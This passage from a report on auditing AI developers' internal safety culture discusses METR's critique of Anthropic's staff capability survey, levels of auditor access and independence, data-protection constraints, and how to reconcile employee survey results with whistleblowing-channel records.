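- After the follow-up, it was 15 of 16 (94%), with one person not answering directly.
- In the published report, it was all 16 (100%).

METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

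The questionnaire's lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 respondents thought the probability was 1% or 45%. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the label on the most important table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could lead staff to understate what the model could do. It recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for probabilities below 1%.

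METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that the report's evidence was not enough to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on April 27 and another that assumed Anthropic would correct the claim about the missing answer.

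Anthropic's next survey, on Claude Mythos Preview, had 18 respondents. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so with three months of further work. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations with the respondents would lower these numbers, as they had before, but this time it published the original answers without holding any. This is better practice, although an auditor should give no weight to a company's guess about what its staff would have said on reflection.

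Selective follow-up would be more damaging in a survey about speaking up. If five of 16 employees said they would not report a danger, and the company messaged only those five to ask what they meant, some would probably change their answers out of the fear the survey was meant to measure. Any follow-up should come from an outsider and go to everyone or to a random sample.

### What can each level of access reveal?

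Suppose a developer shows its auditor a slide stating that 85% of staff would report a safety problem. The auditor then gets access to more and more of the evidence behind the figure:

1. A table of results shows that 300 people responded. Of these, 204 answered "yes", 36 "no" and 60 "not sure". The company left out everyone who was not sure, and 204/240 is 85%. Among all 300, the figure is 68%.
2. The questionnaire shows that the question was "Would you report a serious safety problem, as our policy requires?", which makes "no" an admission of misconduct. The analysis code also removes anyone who did not name their team.
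3. The raw responses show that this rule removed 25 people, of whom five had answered "yes" and 20 "no". With them included, the figure is 209/325, or 64%.
4. The vendor contacts a random 30 of the 209 who answered "yes" and asks whom they would tell. Ten would tell only a teammate. If that third is typical, about 43% of respondents would report the problem to someone with authority, although 30 answers leave a wide margin of error.

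The company did not need to invent a single answer to get from 43% to 85%. Each level of access reveals some errors and leaves others hidden:

| What the auditor sees | Errors it can reveal | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | A missing topic, or a claim broader than the question | How the company calculated the figure |
| Tables of results | Wrong percentages, low response rates, omitted "not sure" answers | Leading questions, removed respondents |
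| Questionnaire and code | Leading questions, odd scoring, rules that exclude people | How many answers each rule changed |
| Raw responses without identifiers | Removed or duplicated answers, divided teams | What people meant, and whether anyone coached them |
| Recontact through an intermediary | Misunderstood questions, coaching | People who never received the survey, and those who hide the truth both times |

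METR's access was roughly at the third level. It could criticise the wording and answer options because it had the questions, but it learned of the missing answer only because Anthropic told it. With the original follow-up messages, it could have found the gap itself. If a company were less candid, an auditor without those messages might miss the error.

The auditor should get the file of raw responses directly from the survey vendor, because the company could delete rows before handing it over. The auditor should also compare the number of rows with the vendor's log of completed surveys.

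Recontact requires someone to keep a link between answers and people. The vendor can give each respondent a random code and keep the table that matches codes to email addresses. The auditor sends a question for certain codes, and the vendor forwards it and returns the replies under the same codes. The auditor does not see names, and the company does not learn whom the auditor contacted. The vendor should send the same message to a random selection of other respondents, so that receiving one doesn't mark a person as a critic.

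### What did respondents agree to?

If the survey invitation said that only the survey firm would see individual answers, an auditor who asks for raw responses after the survey has closed is asking the company to break a promise. The auditor should accept less access this year and get the wording changed for the next survey. The new invitation could read: "An outside auditor, bound by confidentiality, may see individual answers without names. The survey firm may send you a follow-up question, which you can ignore." Some people will answer less frankly as a result, but they will know who may see their answers.

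The privacy promise to employees also has to be accurate. WUTH called the NHS survey "confidential and completely anonymous", but a company that wants to allow respondents to be recontacted can promise only confidentiality.

European data protection law makes it important to name the auditor in advance. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar case in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, had collected written comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. Its privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The court accepted that coded comments might not count as personal data for a recipient that could not identify the writers. But the Board could identify them, so it should have told them about Deloitte when it collected their comments.

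An employer in Europe usually can't rely on staff consent to use their survey data, because regulators doubt that employees feel free to refuse. It normally needs another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in checking that its safety processes work, and should share no more data than the audit requires. Responsibility for the data depends on each organisation's role in the survey. In the UK's civil service survey, the Cabinet Office is the data controller, the body legally responsible for the data, but employers that help select questions and invite staff share that responsibility.

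In some countries, employee representatives also have a say. A German works council must approve staff questionnaires that collect personal information, and has rights over software that could monitor employees. A voluntary, anonymous survey may fall outside the first rule, but a survey that lets the vendor trace answers to individuals is more likely to need approval. A developer with a German office should start talks with the works council months before the survey.

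No contract can guarantee that a court will never see the answers. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep them secret until the speakers died. From 2011, US prosecutors acting for the British authorities demanded some of the recordings, and courts ordered the college to hand several over. The interviewees' agreements included no warning that American law might limit the promise. Someone who sues a developer for retaliation could similarly demand its survey data. The vendor can reduce this risk by deleting the table of codes and addresses after, say, 90 days, but a company that expects a lawsuit may have a legal duty to keep it.

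Confidentiality terms also bind the auditor, and they can protect the company as well as its staff. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact sensitive information or veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic did neither, but a reader who sees only published reviews can't tell how many others a company has blocked. METR wants to limit such rights to redactions, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot in which companies had no right to approve the industry-level report. METR cautions that the pilot was still not designed to provide robust accountability.

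For a staff survey, the agreement should let the company remove trade secrets and details that identify people, but not the response rate, the exact questions or the share of staff who fear retaliation.

### What access and independence would a frontier AI audit need?

In their January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues link the confidence an auditor can claim to the access the auditor had. They define four levels of assurance:

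| Level | Organisational evidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Company statements, some documents and interviews with key staff, over weeks or a few months | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Decision records, incident information and interviews across several departments, over months | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
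| 3, high | Authority to examine any process and interview all relevant staff, over several years | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Several independently selected audit teams, interviews at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They do not consider the top two levels feasible yet. They very roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second.

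A slide with a survey score would fit the first level, where the auditor takes most company statements at face value. At the second level, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and should be able to catch a company that picks out its most favourable results. To do this for a survey, they would need at least the questionnaire, the code and the raw responses.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the company's. Setting the questions and the criteria for success before results arrive would stop either side from changing the criteria afterwards. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but the audit record should document its responses. To protect secrets, auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices.

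The paper recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without adequate justification. If a developer promised staff that nobody outside the survey vendor would see their raw responses, it has a good reason to withhold them, at least for that year. If it also refuses to change the promise for the next survey, the auditor can fairly suspect that the answers are worse than the slide shows.

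Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company, and audit firms to avoid depending on any one client for a large part of their income. They also want a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and audit firms. They say payment should never depend on the findings, but they don't consider this enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work. They therefore call for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit.

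That date has almost arrived, and the six companies that agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31 will presumably choose and pay their own. A company could at least let someone other than its managers commission the work. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary, says the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and urges it to do so next time.

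## How should survey results be checked against reporting records?

Even with full access to an independent survey, an auditor learns only what staff say. Records from a reporting channel, or channel data, show what happened to the concerns that reached it. Comparing the two is a form of triangulation, the researchers' term for checking a finding against independent sources. An auditor can start by counting reports, but a high count can mean either that a company has many problems or that its staff are willing to report them.

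### Why better-led units recorded more errors

Edmondson ran into this difficulty in a study of hospital units published in 1996, three years before her psychological safety scale. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the paper, explains that more drug errors were detected in units with better leadership and teamwork, although she had expected these units to make fewer. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit. The higher a unit's members rated their nurse manager's coaching, the more errors the investigators detected (correlation 0.74).

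Edmondson argues that more errors came to light in open units because staff there were more willing to report them. Her data give this some support. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors that chart review also found. Drug harm that involved no human error, which nobody had a reason to hide, was unrelated to the ratings. A second researcher, who had not seen the survey or the error data, observed the units and ranked them by openness. The ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit.

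With only eight units, though, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the correlations for the two kinds of error may not really differ. Edmondson also couldn't tell how many errors each unit had made, because she knew only about those that somebody detected.

Suppose one team notices 10 problems and reports 80% of them, while another notices 20 and reports 20%. An auditor checking the log will find eight reports from the first team and four from the second, even though the second team noticed twice as many problems.

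Some later hospital studies found the opposite. Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, compared a survey of 1,033 nurses in 78 units with the medication errors those units reported over the next six months. Units whose nurses discussed errors and questioned their own routines reported fewer errors, especially if the nurses also trusted their manager. Vogus and Sutcliffe argue that if better units reported more errors, units with more reports would also do well on other measures of safety. Instead, nurse managers gave those units lower safety ratings. But the managers may have lowered the ratings because they had read the error reports.

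In *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement*, Hata, Nitta and colleagues (2026) found that departments with higher psychological safety at a Japanese hospital reported fewer incidents per employee. The incidents happened before the survey, so they may have lowered psychological safety. The researchers also dropped one of Edmondson's seven statements, about mistakes being held against people, because the answers to it did not fit with those to the other six. That statement is probably the closest to measuring fear of reporting.

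The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. Hata and colleagues left out near misses and counted only incidents that affected patients, which are probably harder to hide. A skipped safety test at an AI developer may have no visible effect for months, so the number of reports of skipped tests could depend heavily on how willing staff are to speak up. The wider evidence is mixed too. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a 2025 review, found a significant relationship between psychological safety and patient safety in five of nine studies.

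### Do companies with more reports do better?

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied the internal reporting systems of more than 900 listed companies. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), they report that a one-standard-deviation increase in system activity was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less in settlements the following year. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. More internal reporting was not associated with more reports to regulators.

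The data included nearly two million reports, according to Pelletier (2019) in *Whistleblower Hotlines*. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, the version published in 2020 also linked a higher volume of reports to fewer and smaller government fines.

These are associations, and good management could explain both the reports and the lower number of lawsuits. Companies with active systems were older and more profitable, and those with weaker governance tended to use their systems less. Stubben and Welch had no access to the text of the reports, so it is hard to know how serious the reports were. The relationship is too weak to judge a single company by, since 6.9% means about seven fewer lawsuits for a company that would otherwise face 100.

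*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety* advises against using reporting rates to judge hospitals at all. Its abstract links more incident reports to fewer legal claims, but its tables only weakly support this. The correlation between all reports and claims per bed was −0.15 and not significant, and hospitals with more claims per bed had more reports of harm.

### Four combinations of survey and log

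An auditor therefore has to read the number of reports alongside the survey. Each combination has more than one plausible explanation:

| Survey climate | Reports | Possible explanations | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Many | Staff trust the channel and use it early, or the company leaves problems unfixed and staff keep reporting them | Whether the reports describe new problems or old ones, and what changed after each |
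| Good | Few | There is little to report, staff settle problems with their managers, or frightened staff gave safe answers | Skipped or failed tests in the release records, and whether anyone raised them |
| Poor | Many | Staff report serious problems despite their fear, or the company punished people who reported and colleagues noticed | What happened to those who reported, and whether the survey score fell before or after |
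| Poor | Few | Fear or futility keeps people quiet, or staff are angry about something else, such as pay, and have little to report | Release records, complaints to regulators, and survey answers about pay |

A good survey result with few reports is the easiest combination to misjudge, because nothing in either source looks wrong. Suppose the auditor searches the release records and finds ten required tests that teams skipped. If staff reported six of them, the reporting rate is 60%, but with only ten cases the 95% confidence interval is 31% to 83%. If staff reported none, then before trusting the survey the auditor should find out whether anyone noticed that the tests were skipped.

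Some staff may not know that the reporting channel exists. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) describes one such dispute. When 21st Century Fox was accused of ignoring a television host's conduct, it said no employee had ever reported misconduct on its anonymous hotline. People familiar with the company's practices said there had been no discussion of a hotline, though the company maintained that it had one.

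Whether a company appears to have "many" reports also depends on how it logs them. NAVEX, which provides reporting systems, gives a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees across 4,052 organisations in its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). Organisations that track every reporting channel record more reports than those that track only some. A developer could therefore move from "few" reports to "many" by starting to log emails to its legal team.

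### Survey questions that match the log

The EU code's Measure 8.3 lists both survey results and the use of reporting channels as indicators, but an auditor can compare them properly only if they cover the same events. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety* found a correlation of only 0.18 between staff saying they had reported an incident in the past month and their hospital's official reporting rate. One reason may be that the survey counted staff who had reported in a single month, whereas the official rate counted reports per 100 admissions over a year.

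A developer can avoid this by asking about the same 12 months as its log:

1. During this period, did you have a safety concern serious enough that someone with authority should have known about it?
2. Did you raise it with anyone? If so, in which month?
3. Which routes did you use? (List each route by the name staff know, and include "my manager", "a meeting or chat" and "an informal talk with the safety officer".)
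4. What happened? (I heard nothing, I got a reply, someone investigated, something changed, it is still open.)
5. Did anyone treat you worse afterwards, for example by giving you a poor review or leaving you out of meetings?

People with several concerns should answer about the most serious one and say how many others they raised. The auditor can then compare answers about route and month with the log, answers about outcome with the case files, and answers about treatment with retaliation claims. These details could easily identify someone, so the company should see only company-wide totals.

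### Twenty-five people and nine reports

Suppose all 500 employees of a developer answer these questions. Sixty had a serious concern, and 40 of them raised it. Twenty-five of those 40 say they used a formal channel, but the log holds only nine reports. That is 1.8 reports per 100 employees, slightly above NAVEX's median, so a comparison with other companies would not reveal a problem.

| Possible cause of the gap | Test |
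|---|---|
| Several people reported the same matter | Count the people in each case file as well as the files |
| Staff and the company mean different things by "formal" | Compare the routes staff ticked with the policy, then search the records of those routes |
| People misremember, or say they reported because it sounds better | Compare the months they gave with the log, including the months just before the period |
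| The company lost reports or never logged them | Compare the hotline provider's records with the company's log, and send test reports by every route |

Merging duplicate reports can make a log understate how many people raised concerns. Soltes quotes a forensic audit manager at the security company ADT, who found more than seven hotline calls over two years that could have exposed a single theft scheme. If a company records seven such calls as one case, its log shows the right number of problems but not how many people came forward.

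Survey results and reporting records can differ because of how a company defines a report. Under Anthropic's February 2026 reporting policy, for example, an informal conversation about a possible breach doesn't count as a report unless someone formally submits it. An engineer who talked to the responsible officer could honestly say in a survey that she had raised her concern, even though the log correctly had no record of it. The auditor needs to know how many of these conversations took place, so the officer should count them, without recording names, and note how many led to a report.

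OpenAI's policy could produce similar gaps, because the compliance team has no obvious way to count the safety concerns that staff raise in ordinary work discussions. Misconduct reports can go to a manager, human resources, the legal team or several other places. Contract workers should first tell their own employer about misconduct that doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency, so another company may hold some records. Managers are supposed to pass concerns on, but an auditor should check that they do, because the panel that reviewed Boeing could not verify that managers there did.

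Reports can also fail to reach the company. Soltes tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by sending each one four inquiries about possible misconduct. One in five companies had at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. More than 90% of companies responded in good time, so trouble getting a report through was more common than trouble getting an answer.

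The survey is anonymous, so the auditor can't match each respondent to a file, but can compare totals by route and month. The result might look like this:

| | People |
|---|---|
| Said they used a formal channel | 25 |
| Appear in the nine case files | 14 |
| Spoke informally to the safety officer | 6 |
| Gave a month before the period began | 2 |
| Used a web form whose reports never reached the log | 2 |
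| Unexplained | 1 |

Most of the gap is harmless. The two lost web reports matter most, although they account for only 8% of the people who said they had used a formal channel. An auditor who ignored differences below 10% would have missed them.

Equal totals do not prove that the log is complete. If 25 people said they had reported and the log held 25 reports, one person might have filed ten of them and 15 others one each. The log would then cover only 16 people, and at least nine would be missing. A log can also hold more reports than survey answers would account for, because former employees and outsiders use reporting channels too. NAVEX found that third parties made about 10% of reports where it knew the reporter's relationship to the organisation.

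### Interviews, leavers and pay records

The auditor can't tell from the survey or the log why 20 of the 60 people with a concern told nobody. Interviews might reveal why, but a random sample of 20 of the 500 employees has only about a 56% chance of including at least one of the people who stayed silent. It would be better to interview some employees chosen at random and others who worked on a release where the records show a skipped test. The auditor should pick both groups from the staff list rather than let the company suggest names.

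Exit interviews can reveal concerns that people did not raise while they worked at the company. The auditor should ask for the original notes and check whether each safety concern in them appears in the reporting log. If someone told human resources on her last day that her team had ignored a failed test, and nobody passed this on, the company has missed a report even though she never used the hotline. Departing employees may exaggerate, or stay silent to protect a reference, so the auditor should treat their accounts as leads to follow up.

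Pay and promotion records can show how the company treated people who reported. A count of proven retaliation cases is not enough, because retaliation is hard to prove. In NAVEX's data, organisations substantiated only 16% of retaliation reports, against a median of 44% for reports of all kinds, though many of the retaliation claims may have been unfounded. OpenAI's policy also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from retaliation. A company with a similar policy could classify a bad review after a report as performance management, and the review would not appear in its retaliation records.

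Suppose four of the 14 people in the case files received a lower performance rating than the year before, compared with 10% of colleagues in similar jobs. At that rate, the expected number is 1.4, and chance alone would produce four or more about 4% of the time. This doesn't prove retaliation, since the people who reported may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. The auditor should check whether each manager knew about the report before giving the rating. If the managers of all four knew, and the people whose managers didn't know kept their ratings, the case for retaliation would be much stronger.

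This check requires names, so someone who already knows who reported should link the records and give the auditor a coded file. The check can't cover people who reported anonymously.

### When agreement adds little

Checking survey results against other sources works well only if the sources are likely to be wrong for different reasons. But an employee who fears retaliation may avoid the hotline, give a safe answer in the survey and tell an interviewer that everything is fine, so all three sources would be falsely reassuring.

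Suppose each of the three sources has a 30% chance of looking fine when staff are hiding problems. All three will look fine in 2.7% of such cases if their errors are independent, but in 30% if fear distorts all three together. Consider an auditor who starts with a 50% chance that staff are hiding problems and assumes that a healthy company always looks fine. If all three sources look fine, the auditor should lower that estimate to about 3% if the errors are independent, but only to 23% if fear distorts them together.

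Sources can also share more ordinary errors. A survey and an interview sample drawn from the same staff list will both miss contractors if the list omits them. A board update, an annual compliance summary and a slide for the auditor may all repeat the same count from one log, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the count is accurate.

One participant in *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness*, a study based on interviews with 51 people in and around the NHS, asked how an organisation would know that its staff were reluctant to raise concerns with anybody. Asking more staff helps only if some of them will talk. Test logs, release approvals and records of changes to code are more useful because software creates many of them automatically, whether or not anyone feels safe. However, the company may not keep these records complete, and they don't show who noticed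 a problem.

### What an auditor can write

The wording of an audit conclusion should match the evidence behind it:

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A survey alone | "Of the 60% of staff who responded, 85% said they would report a serious safety problem." | "Staff report serious safety problems." |
| A survey and matching channel data | "Most respondents said they would use the channels. We traced the reports that staff said they had made, and the company handled them as its policy requires." | "The company hears about all serious problems." |
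| Both, plus an independent count of problems | "Staff had reported six of the ten skipped tests that we found in the release records." | "Staff report 60% of safety problems." |
| A conflict the auditor can mostly explain | "Twenty-five people said they had used a formal channel, and the log held nine reports. Shared reports and informal talks explain most of the gap, but two reports never reached the log." | "The survey and the log are broadly consistent." |
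| A conflict the auditor can't explain | "The survey and the log disagree, and we could not establish why. We reach no conclusion on whether the log is complete." | The more favourable figure on its own, or an average of the two |

When the survey results and reporting records conflict, the auditor should publish both figures, the tests performed, and whatever remains unexplained. The auditor should not use well-handled case files to dismiss a poor survey result, or a good result to excuse the two lost reports.
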